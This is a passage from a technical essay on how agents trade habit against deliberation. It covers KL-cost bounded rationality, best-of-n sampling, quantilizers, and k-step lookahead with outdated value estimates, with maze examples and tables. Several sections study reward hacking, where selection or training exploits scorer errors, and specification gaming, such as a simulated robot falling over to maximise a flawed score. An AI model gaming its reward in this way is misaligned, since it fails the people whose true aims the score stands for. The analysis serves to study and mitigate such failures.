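This holds because Q*_U(s₀, a₀) is the expected first reward plus γ times the expected value of V*_U(s₁). The first loss therefore subtracts γV*_U(s₁), and the second loss adds it back. The same cancellation happens at each later step, leaving V*_U(s₀) minus the rewards that the blind policy collects, which is its shortfall.

Suppose the blind animal in the equal-needs maze always turns left twice. The first turn is wrong if it needs salt or warmth, so the expected loss at A is 0.5. The second turn is wrong if it needs water, which adds 0.25. If it needs salt or warmth, it loses nothing more at B, because both boxes there are worthless to it. The two losses add up to the gain of 0.75.

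If a long corridor leads to A, walking down it is the right action whatever the animal needs, so each step has a loss of zero and adds nothing to the gain. The animal can walk down the corridor out of habit and consult its need only when it reaches A. If it waits until after the first turn, it will be on the wrong side half the time, and its average reward falls to 0.5.

A step that all informed agents take can still be wrong for a blind agent. In the mash example, hungry and thirsty animals that know their needs both turn left at A. The blind animal does better to turn right, because it wouldn't know which way to go at B.

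### Partial adaptation

So far, the agent has either ignored U or fitted its choice perfectly to U. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, set out a theory that also covers the cases in between. The agent starts with a default policy p₀, which gives each option a probability before any deliberation. Deliberation changes p₀ into a new policy p. If each option a is a whole route through the maze, U(a) is that route's score.

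The cost of the change depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p‖p₀) = Σₐ p(a) log[p(a)/p₀(a)]

It is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats, where 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. The agent maximises its expected utility minus this cost:

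F(p) = Σₐ p(a)U(a) − (1/β)KL(p‖p₀)

With KL in nats, each nat of change costs the agent 1/β units of utility, so a higher β makes adaptation cheaper.

The solution is p*(a) = p₀(a)exp(βU(a))/Z, where Z is the sum of p₀(a)exp(βU(a)) over all options and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, take the logarithm of the solution, which gives βU(a) = log[p*(a)/p₀(a)] + log Z. Substituting this for U(a) in F(p) leaves

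F(p) = (1/β)[log Z − KL(p‖p*)]

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is smallest when p = p*, where the divergence is zero. So p* is the best policy, and its net value is (1/β) log Z. As β approaches zero, the agent's policy approaches its default. As β grows without bound, the agent in the limit always picks the best option among those to which its default gives nonzero probability.

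*Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) starts from a fixed limit on how far, in bits, the agent can move from its default. The same trade-off follows, and the limit determines β. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) lets utility depend on the state of the world and averages the information penalty over those states. If that state is the animal's need, the formula gives a separate adapted policy for each need.

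In the equal-needs maze, with a default probability of 0.25 for each route and β = 2, the right route has a weight of e² ≈ 7.39 and each wrong route a weight of 1, so the animal picks the right box with probability 7.39/10.39 ≈ 0.71. The divergence from its default is about 0.68 bits, compared with 2 bits for picking the right box every time. With about a third of the bits, the animal gets about three-fifths of the full gain of 0.75.

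At this penalty per bit, the animal does better to adapt partially than to choose with certainty. Certainty takes 2 bits, which subtracts 0.69 units of utility and leaves the animal with 0.31. Partial adaptation subtracts only 0.23 and leaves it with 0.48, while sticking to the default would leave it with 0.25.

A well-chosen default lowers the average number of bits needed. Suppose the animal is hungry on 70% of trips and its default probabilities match the frequencies of its needs. Going to the food with certainty then takes 0.51 bits, while going to any other box takes 3.32. The average is 1.36 bits, compared with 2 bits for a uniform default. In both mazes, this average equals the information that the animal's choice carries about its need. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) connects this to rate-distortion theory, the study of how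 accurately a signal can be reproduced with a limited number of bits.

### Whether bits measure computing effort

One objection is that the divergence measures how much behaviour changes, which may have little to do with how much the agent computes. An animal that has memorised a route for each need can change its behaviour by the full 2 bits with a single look-up. A chess program can examine a million positions and still play the move it would have played anyway, and the divergence is then zero bits. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Fox, 2016) even applies information limits to reactive agents, restricting how much information can pass from their sensors to their actions.

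Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, concede that researchers don't agree on how to interpret the theory's quantities. They defend the theory by connecting bits with search. If an agent draws options at random until it hits a target that has probability q, it needs 1/q draws on average. They look for a measure of difficulty that varies continuously with q, rises as q falls, and adds up across the stages of a search. Only a logarithm meets these conditions, so difficulty is proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws, and each extra bit doubles that number.

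They also describe a search that produces the adapted policy exactly. The agent draws an option from its default policy and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(a) − U*)), where U* is the highest score available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. At β = 2, the animal always accepts the right route and accepts a wrong one with probability e⁻² ≈ 0.14. Each draw therefore ends the search with probability 0.35, and the animal needs 2.84 draws on average. The same calculation for other values of β gives:

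| β | Probability of the right box | KL divergence (bits) | Average draws | Logarithm of average draws (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 1.90 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 2.84 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.83 | 3.92 | 1.97 |
| No limit | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The two measures in bits match only in the first and last rows. In the derivation by Ortega and colleagues, the total difficulty is the divergence plus the average difficulty of getting the chosen option accepted. The right route is always accepted, so it adds no difficulty. At β = 2, the animal ends up with a wrong route on 29% of trips, and those trips account for the other 0.83 bits. So for this kind of search, the divergence is a lower bound on the logarithm of the effort.

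Because of the connection with search, the effort a large problem takes depends on how common good options are under the default, not on how many options there are in total. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million options and found that the number the agent inspected rose roughly in proportion to their equivalent of β, while each increase in effort improved the result by less.

The connection doesn't hold for other methods of choosing. An animal that crosses off each route it rejects finds the right one after an average of 2.5 draws instead of 4, and the animal with memorised routes doesn't need to draw. The random search also requires the agent to know U*, or at least an upper bound on it, in advance.

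*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) supports a different reply, in which the agent never calculates an information cost. It plans until something interrupts it, and to an outside observer it appears to have traded utility against information. Ortega and colleagues favour this picture partly because it avoids a regress, in which an agent that had to work out how much thinking was worthwhile would also have to work out whether that calculation was worthwhile, and so on. But an observer who sees only the final choices can't tell how much computing came before the interruption, and would have to count or time the agent's operations to measure it.

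## Drawing several candidates and taking the best

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler search than the one Ortega and colleagues describe, and it doesn't require an upper bound on the scores. The agent draws n candidates independently from a fixed distribution, called the proposer, scores each one with the current reward function, and acts on the highest-scoring one. In Sourbut's terms, this is a reaction when n = 1 and a deliberation when n is larger.

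Suppose the animal in the four-box maze imagines routes at random, drawing each of the four with probability 0.25. After n draws, it fails only if every draw missed the right box, which happens with probability 0.75ⁿ. Its chance of success is therefore 1 − 0.75ⁿ, which is 0.25 for one draw, 0.68 for four, 0.90 for eight and 0.99 for 16. Four draws don't guarantee success, even though there are only four routes, because the animal may imagine the same route twice.

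### How the best score grows

In the maze a candidate is either right or worthless, but in most problems candidates can also score somewhere in between. Suppose the candidates' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n falls below a value u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the best score averages n/(n + 1). That is 0.5 for one draw, 0.8 for four and 0.94 for 16.

The same fraction, n/(n + 1), is the chance that the best of n draws beats one fresh draw, whatever the distribution of scores, as long as there are no ties. Each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the fresh one is the highest with probability 1/(n + 1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the chance of beating a fresh draw is at most n/(n + 1) in general.

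If scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, there is no highest possible score, but progress is slow. The best of 10 averages 1.54, the best of 100 averages 2.51, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.24. A short argument shows why. Let M be the highest of the n scores. For any positive t, e^(tM) is at most the sum of e^(ts) over all the scores s, and that sum has expected value n·e^(t²/2). Because the exponential function is convex, e^(tE[M]) is no larger than E[e^(tM)]. Taking logarithms gives

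E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n). To double this bound, the agent has to raise the number of draws to the fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000.

### How far the choice moves from the proposer

The KL divergence from the previous section measures how much best-of-n changes the agent's behaviour. Rank every possible candidate by score and let u be its position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under the proposer, u is evenly spread, with density 1. The best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the chosen candidates, and since ln u averages −1/n for them, it comes to

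KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula is only an upper bound, although many papers on language models treated it as exact. The formula's derivation assumes a continuous range of candidates, so that no draw ever repeats. It is nearly exact if n²δ is far below 1, where δ is the probability of the most likely single candidate. Long answers from a language model can meet this condition, since any particular wording is improbable, but a yes-or-no answer can't. If the two answers are equally likely and one is better, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 1 bit, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

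The maze shows the same gap, since its true divergence can't exceed 2 bits.

| Draws | Chance of the right box | True divergence (bits) | Formula (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 1.37 | 1.74 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.90 | 2.65 |

The policy p* from the previous section achieves the highest average score for a given divergence. A language model can't sample from it directly, because that would mean summing over every possible continuation of a text. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) approximate p* by taking the best of n draws, where n is one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution. For evenly spread scores, the method's divergence is at most 0.007 nats above that of the p* with the same average score.

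### Changing the scorer and keeping the proposer

Scoring is separate from proposing, so when the animal goes from thirsty to short of salt, it can keep imagining routes at random and score them by the new need. Its next choice will then suit that need. It can also rescore routes it imagined while thirsty. Best-of-n therefore passes the behavioural test described earlier, provided that the agent can apply the new reward function and the proposer generates a good candidate.

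If each draw is good with probability p, then at least one of n draws is good with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is zero, more draws don't help. An animal that never imagines turning right at A won't find the salt, however well it scores the routes it does imagine.

A proposer trained on an old reward function is an intermediate case. Suppose the animal trained while hungry, so that it imagines "left, left" 97% of the time and each other route 1% of the time. When it is hungry, one draw is nearly always enough. When it becomes thirsty, the chance that its draws include the route to water is only 15% with 16 draws, 63% with 100, and 95% with about 300.

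Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this property with a coverage coefficient. For a target policy π* and a proposer p₀, it is

C = E[π*(a)/p₀(a)]

where the average is over actions a that π* would choose. A high C means that the proposer rarely offers what the target policy would do. If π* always takes the route to water, C is 4 for the animal that imagines all routes equally and 100 for the animal that trained while hungry.

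### Training a policy on the same scores

A designer can also use the scores to train the proposer, so that its first draw is usually good. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises the same kind of objective that p* maximises. The extra computation then happens during training, and each later decision takes a single draw. Best-of-n needs no training beyond that of the proposer and the scorer, but the agent must draw and score n candidates at every decision.

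Best-of-n can be combined with training. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta used best-of-n answers as training examples for its language model Llama 2. They also cite several experiments in which best-of-n gave better results than reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence.

Training can also narrow what the proposer covers. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) studies language models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. It measures coverage by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, averaged over problems. It estimates this from 256 answers per problem, by calculating the share of all sets of k answers drawn from those 256 that contain a correct one.

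Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. Its average success with one answer rises from 10% to 45%. With 256 answers, it used to solve both problems almost every time, and now it solves only one. If a later reward function favoured the answers the model no longer produces, none of them would be among the candidates to select.

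### When the score is wrong

The main objection to best-of-n is that real scores contain errors, so taking the highest score favours candidates with large positive errors. An agent that mispredicts the results of its actions has the same problem, even if its reward function is right. Economists call this the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

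Half of the apparent gain is real when true values and errors are independent and normal with equal variance. Let a candidate's score be S = V + E, where V is its true value and E is the error, both with mean 0 and variance 1. By symmetry, on average half of S comes from V and half from E, so the expected value of V given S is S/2. The agent chooses by score alone, so this also holds for the winner. The highest of 100 independent standard normal draws averages 2.51, and S has a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 100 scores averages 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55. That candidate's true value averages half as much, 1.77.

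In general, if the variances are σ_V² and σ_E², the fraction of the apparent gain that is real is σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_E²). An agent that knows this can correct its expectations by multiplying every score by that fraction. This prevents disappointment but doesn't improve the agent's choice, because the same candidate still comes first. If some candidates' scores were less reliable than others, the correction could change the choice, because the agent would multiply those scores by a smaller fraction.

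With normal errors, the average true value of the chosen candidate keeps rising with n, at about 71% of what an exact scorer would achieve. Heavy-tailed errors, whose extremes are much more common than in a normal distribution, are worse. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t², for t of at least 1. We then expect one error above √n among n candidates. With 10,000 candidates, that error is above 100, while the best true value is only about 3.85. The agent in effect picks the candidate with the largest error, and if errors are unrelated to value, that candidate is on average no better than a single random draw.

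A rare fault in the scorer can have the same result. Suppose scores are exact except that one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug and gets a score of 100 whatever it is worth. The following table gives the average true value of the chosen candidate:

| Draws | Exact scorer | Normal error | Fault in one candidate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
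| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

At 100 draws, the faulty scorer does better than the one with normal errors because it is exact for nearly every candidate. At 10,000 draws, the agent almost certainly draws a candidate that triggers the bug and loses all the benefit of searching. If such candidates are harmful, the agent does worse than it would without deliberating.

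Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a bounded true reward, this curve has at most one turning point as n grows. The true reward may rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on how it varies with the score. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", though it also allows steady improvement. They use "reward hacking" to mean that the true reward falls while the score still climbs.

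Huang and colleagues derive a limit on the damage from the scorer's average error. Let ε² be the mean squared error over candidates from the proposer. Best-of-n can't choose any candidate more than n times as often as the proposer would offer it, so the mean squared error over chosen candidates is at most nε², and the mean error is at most √(nε²). Leaving out constants and a logarithm, they bound the shortfall from the target policy by

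C/n + √(nε²)

The first term falls as the agent draws more candidates, because it is less likely to miss a good one. The second rises, because the agent is more likely to draw rare candidates that the scorer may misjudge. With the n that best balances the two, the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), so reducing the scorer's error by a factor of 1,000 improves the guarantee for best-of-n only by a factor of 100. Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which best-of-n can do no better than this, although another method can achieve a shortfall proportional to ε.

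### Quantilizers

One reply to the objection is to stop taking the best candidate. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a system told to make money on the stock market. If the reward function counts only profit, a maximiser might choose a strategy that makes the most money but also crashes the market. A quantilizer ranks the proposer's actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to the proposer's probabilities. With q = 1 it copies the proposer, and as q approaches zero its choice approaches the best action the proposer could ever offer.

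The guarantee follows from the definition, because restricting the choice to a fraction q of the proposer's probability makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before. Suppose each action a has a nonnegative cost c(a) that the score leaves out. If the proposer's average cost is k, the quantilizer's is at most k/q. For example, if human traders do an average of $1,000 of uncounted damage per decision, a 0.1-quantilizer that uses them as its proposer does an average of at most $10,000. This bound holds however the costs are distributed and however badly the designer chose the score. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same worst-case cost achieves a higher average score.

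Best-of-n can make an action at most n times as likely, so it obeys the same limit with n = 1/q. A comment on *explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction to the idea, describes taking the best of n as simpler than quantilizing and almost as good. When scores follow a standard normal distribution, the best of 10 averages 1.54 and a 0.1-quantilizer averages 1.75. In practice, the two methods differ in how they use extra computing time. A best-of-n agent raises n, which loosens the limit. A quantilizer can draw a million candidates to find more exactly where the top tenth begins, while q stays at 0.1.

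In the example with the faulty scorer, a 0.1-quantilizer picks a faulty candidate 1% of the time and averages a true value of about 1.74, however many candidates it draws. Best-of-n does better with 100 draws, averaging 2.27, but worse with 1,000 or more.

So the guarantee means a lower score whenever the score is right. The guarantee can also be too weak to matter. If traders crash the market once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer may do it once in 100,000, which a designer might find unacceptable. MIRI adds that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. If a disaster takes ten particular actions in a row, and the agent quantilizes each one separately with q = 0.1, the disaster could be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the proposer.

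The case for quantilizing also depends on the assumption that hidden costs are never negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits an action's true value into the part the score counts and a hidden part, which may be good or bad. If there is a limit to how good the hidden part can be, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If there is a limit only to how bad it can be, either maximising the score or copying the demonstrations gives a better guarantee. If there is no limit in either direction, only copying gives any guarantee.

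Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot that was supposed to travel forward was scored on leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise that score fell over. Quantilizers trained on the best-scoring human demonstrations did better than the maximisers in all three tasks. Compared with copying all the demonstrations, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. The guarantee applied only in one of those two, a pinball game, and even there it didn't strictly cover the agents, because they learned from a limited sample of demonstrations and reproduced them imperfectly.

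### Searching with an exact score

Some industrial problems come with a simulator that scores any proposed solution, so the winner's curse doesn't arise within the simulation. *Breaking the Performance Ceiling in Reinforcement Learning requires Inference Strategies* (Chalumeau, Rajaonarivonivelomanantsoa and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a trained policy gains from several attempts at such problems, using 17 tasks that existing methods did badly on. Thirteen involved robots fetching goods in a warehouse, two were team battles in the video game StarCraft, and two required routing wires on a circuit board without crossing them.

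The researchers trained every policy until it stopped improving. They then compared a single attempt with 30 seconds of search, which ran up to 64 attempts in parallel and kept the best. The most successful search improved on the best single-attempt results by 45% on average, with gains from 9.5% to 126% across the tasks.

Most of that gain came from methods other than plain best-of-n. The leading method, COMPASS, gives the policy an extra input that selects among many styles of play, then searches for the style that suits the problem. It requires additional training and uses each batch of attempts to guide the next. Sampling repeatedly from an unchanged policy improved least with more parallel attempts, though with only 30 seconds available it did better than retraining the policy on the problem during the search. In a separate test on Craftax, a single-player survival game, 30 seconds of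 plain sampling raised performance by 37%.

Training and testing used the same reward function, so these gains show how far the trained policies fell short of what was achievable on particular problems, not the benefit of adapting to a new reward function. The setting also favours search, because the agent can try a complete solution in the simulator and discard it without penalty.

### Repeated sampling from language models

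Language models can produce many answers to a question, and a few fields have a checker that can identify a correct one, such as a program that verifies formal proofs. With such a checker, the system's accuracy equals its coverage, which is the share of questions for which at least one of its answers is correct. Elsewhere, a common method is to take the answer that occurs most often.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains why coverage can keep rising while majority voting stalls. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but also that the most probable answer wins the vote. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Sixteen samples include the right answer 99.7% of the time, but as the number of samples grows, the chance that the right answer wins the vote falls towards zero. Voting over many samples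 is then less accurate than taking the first answer.

A learned scorer may recover only some of the correct answers that sampling produces. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that, on a difficult set of geometry problems, going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage from 60.32% to 68.93% but raised accuracy with a learned selection method only from 37.87% to 37.99%. The method recovered 12.54% of the gap between majority voting and coverage. Using a larger model as the proposer raised coverage by 2.80 percentage points and accuracy after selection by 0.58 points, a gain small enough to be chance.

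Extra candidates can help more when the scorer is stronger. In *Mid-Harness* (2026), a small language model carried out tasks on a computer's command line. At each step it proposed several actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, chose which one to run. The system completed 64.63% of tasks with four proposals per step and 68.03% with eight. The small model was the same in both cases, so it must have been proposing useful actions that it would not reliably have chosen itself. But the stronger model's own knowledge of the tasks also contributed to the results, and using both models costs more than running the small one alone.

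Results like these are hard to predict from separate tests of the proposer and the scorer. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of evidence on how to allocate computing power, recommends measuring them together on the candidates they produce. Selection changes which candidates the scorer judges, so a scorer that is accurate on typical answers may be unreliable on the ones it ranks highest.

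When a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, selects the best of n candidates, accuracy can rise and then fall as n grows. Huang and colleagues observed this on school mathematics problems, whose correct answers are known. The reward model's scores stayed high even as accuracy declined. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, accepts candidates at random, with a probability that depends on how far the score exceeds a threshold. A separate setting controls how strongly it favours high scores, so drawing more candidates doesn't strengthen that preference, and its accuracy didn't decline in this way.

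Khalaf and colleagues studied the decline with a larger set of answers, using 800 prompts and 12,600 answers to each. They treated one reward model's scores as the true reward and trained much smaller models to imitate its preferences from between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where selecting by a small model's score eventually lowered the true reward as n grew, choosing n well avoided the loss. So did a softer rule that draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λS), where S is its score and λ sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. When a small model's higher scores always went with lower true reward, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the scores. Because the true reward was itself a learned model's score, the experiment shows how one model's errors mislead a search, but it is weaker evidence of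 how well the chosen answers would please people.

In a more controlled test, the same researchers made the score wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers to one prompt. With about 50 or more draws, the softer rule with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than taking the highest-scoring answer. Their procedure for finding such settings needs true scores for a sample of answers, perhaps from human judges or from a model too expensive to use every time. The right setting depends on how the score and the true reward are related, so a designer who changes the scorer has to collect true scores again to know how hard to search.

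## Looking ahead with a model of the environment

Best-of-n sampling requires a score for each complete candidate. If a candidate is a sequence of actions, the agent needs a model to predict where the sequence leads before scoring it. The number of sequences also grows with every step. If an agent chooses between two actions at each step, there are four sequences of two steps but about a million of 20 steps. Most planners therefore look only k steps ahead and use a stored value function to estimate the rewards after that.

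### One decision by k-step lookahead

To score a sequence of k actions from state s₀, the agent uses its model to predict the states s₁ to s_k. It applies the current reward function to each step, which gives r₁ to r_k, and looks up a stored value V̂(s_k) for the state where the sequence ends. The score is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k + γᵏV̂(s_k)

The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, observes where it ends up, and plans again from there. Engineers call this model predictive control.

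If outcomes are uncertain, the best second action may depend on what the first one did, so a fixed sequence of actions is too rigid. The agent instead has to consider the possible outcomes of each action, find the best next action after each outcome, and average the results.

The animal with a map of the four-box maze looks ahead two steps (k = 2). Every route it imagines ends in a box, where the trip is over, so it doesn't need a stored value.

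### What an inaccurate stored value can cost

Suppose the model and the reward function are exact, but the stored value of any state may be wrong by up to ε. Let Q̂_k(s, a) be the best score of any k-step plan that begins with action a. If the agent used the true optimal value V* at the end of each plan, Q̂_k(s, a) would equal Q*(s, a), since k well-chosen steps followed by the best possible continuation are the best the agent can do after a. Using V̂ instead changes the score of each plan by at most γᵏε, so it changes the best score by no more than that:

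|Q̂_k(s, a) − Q*(s, a)| ≤ γᵏε

Now let a* be the optimal action and a the one the agent picks. In the worst case, the agent overrates a by γᵏε and underrates a* by γᵏε, so a can be worse than a* by at most 2γᵏε. This difference is the loss L(s, a) that divided the gain among the steps of a trip earlier. The total shortfall is the discounted sum of such losses, and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so

Shortfall ≤ 2γᵏε/(1 − γ)

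Singh and Yee published a bound of this kind for k = 1 in 1994. With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and two actions per step, it gives:

| Steps of lookahead | Largest possible shortfall | Sequences to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 1,048,576 |

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can fall short by more than 10, so a bound of 18 guarantees nothing. Looking seven steps further roughly halves the bound but multiplies the number of sequences by 128.

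An agent can lose the full 18. Suppose it is in a room where each step it stays gives a reward of −1.8. It can leave for a garden, and both leaving and being in the garden give a reward of 0. The true value of both places is 0, since the agent can leave the room at once, but its stored values are 1 for the room and −1 for the garden. With k = 1, staying scores −1.8 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.9, and leaving scores 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. If the agent breaks the tie by staying, it faces the same choice at the next step and may stay forever, for a total discounted reward of −1.8/(1 − 0.9) = −18. With k = 2, leaving at once scores −0.81 and any plan that starts by staying scores −2.61, so the agent leaves.

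### Searching only part of the tree

No program can enumerate every sequence of moves in a game like Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and roughly 250 moves per turn, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Monte Carlo tree search instead adds one position at a time to a tree of possible continuations, mostly along promising lines. In the version DeepMind used for its Go program AlphaGo Zero, a neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, called a prior, and an estimate of the chance of winning.

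Each round of the search starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position that isn't in it yet. The program adds that position, evaluates it with the network, and uses the result to update the average value of every move on the path. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that, at each branch, the program prefers moves with a high average value, a high prior and few visits so far. After perhaps several hundred rounds, it favours the move it tried most often.

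A planner can't list every action a robot arm could take, because each joint can turn by any amount. Planners for such machines usually draw whole sequences of actions at random, run each one through the model, and keep the best, which is best-of-n applied to sequences. The cross-entropy method repeats this in rounds, each time keeping the best-scoring fraction of the batch, fitting a new proposer to those sequences, and drawing the next batch from that proposer.

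Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, proved how well a simpler planner can perform in any environment with a simulator. For each action in the current state, the planner draws C random next states from the simulator. It repeats this from each of those states, down to depth H, and gives the deepest states a value of zero. Then it works backwards, averaging over the samples for each action and taking the best action at each state. With m actions, the running time is on the order of (mC)ᴴ.

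The number of states in the environment doesn't appear in this formula because the planner needs only the average value of the possible next states. A few samples can estimate that average well, even when there are a billion possible next states and far too few samples to estimate how likely each one is. Standard methods that compute a value for every state take longer as the number of states grows.

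The amount of computation grows exponentially with the depth H, which depends on the discount factor and on how close to optimal the agent has to be. Kearns and colleagues show that no planner can avoid this without further assumptions. Using their guarantee as it stands would also take far too much computation. With two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and an allowed shortfall of 1, their formulas give a depth of 79 and about 55 billion samples per action at each state, so the full tree would contain more than 10⁸⁰⁰ states. The theorem shows that a huge number of states isn't an obstacle in itself, but practical planners still need a stored value to keep the depth manageable.

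### When the stored value comes from an old reward function

Lookahead applies the current reward function to the k steps it simulates. For later steps, it relies on the value estimate V̂. If the agent learned V̂ under an old reward function, V̂ still estimates the later rewards according to that function.

Suppose an animal learned its stored values in the four-box maze while hungry. The value of junction B is 1, because the food is one turn away, and the value of C is 0. Now the animal needs salt. With k = 1, it sees that neither turn at A gives an immediate reward, so it compares the stored values and turns left toward B. At B, it looks one step ahead into the food and water boxes, scores both as 0, and gets no reward. With k = 2, it looks into all four boxes from A, scores them by its current need, and goes straight to the salt.

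| Current need | Habit learned while hungry | Lookahead with k = 1 | Lookahead with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Water | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Salt | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Warmth | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

One step of lookahead is enough to find the water only because the water is on the same side as the food. If ten steps of corridor separated A from the next junction, the animal would need k = 12 to choose correctly at A.

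The bound on the shortfall still holds after the reward function changes, but ε becomes the difference between the old values and the new optimal ones. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, values range from 0 to 10, so ε can rise from 1 to 10. Twenty steps of lookahead then guarantee a shortfall of at most 24, which is again uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 10 anyway. To restore the bound of 2.4, the agent has to look 42 steps ahead, which means over four trillion action sequences if there are two actions per step.

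In tree search, the priors also go out of date. A move that is good under the new reward function but was bad under the old one probably has a low prior, so the program will rarely try it. Selecting moves by value doesn't help much when the values are equally out of date. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero* notes that search improves a policy only if its value estimates are accurate enough. If someone gave a program like AlphaZero the aim of losing at chess but left its network unchanged, it would play sensibly only when its search reached the end of the game.

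If V̂ is outdated, the agent can look further ahead, or ignore V̂ and plan on the predicted rewards alone. It can also use background planning to recompute V̂ under the new reward function, and keep choosing actions by lookahead while the recomputed values spread through the states.

### Search in Go and Hex

The best-known measurements of search come from board games, where the goal is the same in training and in play, so they measure how well search corrects a trained policy's mistakes but not whether it can follow a new goal. Most of them are also several years old.

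AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and it searched before every move. DeepMind (2017) reported that it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated a human champion. In the Elo ratings used to compare players, a lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning. According to *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019), AlphaGo Zero with search was rated about 2,000 points above the same network without search in the published data, which, taken literally, means odds of 100,000 to 1.

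Search during training may partly explain such a large gap. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that AlphaZero played optimally against an oracle opponent when it used search, but did considerably worse when the researchers removed the search. The network had learned a policy good enough to guide a search, and training hadn't required more than that.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates the rating of KataGo, a later Go program, with different amounts of search. Without search, the network was rated 2,738, the level of a weak professional. Eight rounds of search per move raised its rating to about 3,063, and 512 rounds raised it to about 4,500, over 600 points above the best human. Between 8 and 512 rounds, each doubling added about 240 points. These estimates assume that rating differences between versions of the program also hold in games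 against people. They also describe KataGo's strength against typical opponents; the paper's main result is that a program trained specifically to exploit KataGo could beat it.

Search and training can partly replace each other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied this in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages of training. He then had snapshots play on the largest board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. For each tenfold increase in training computation, the agent could play equally well with about 15 times less search, until it was not searching at all.

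Jones had expected play to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that search has to improve the agent's play in only one position, while training has to improve it in every position that might come up.

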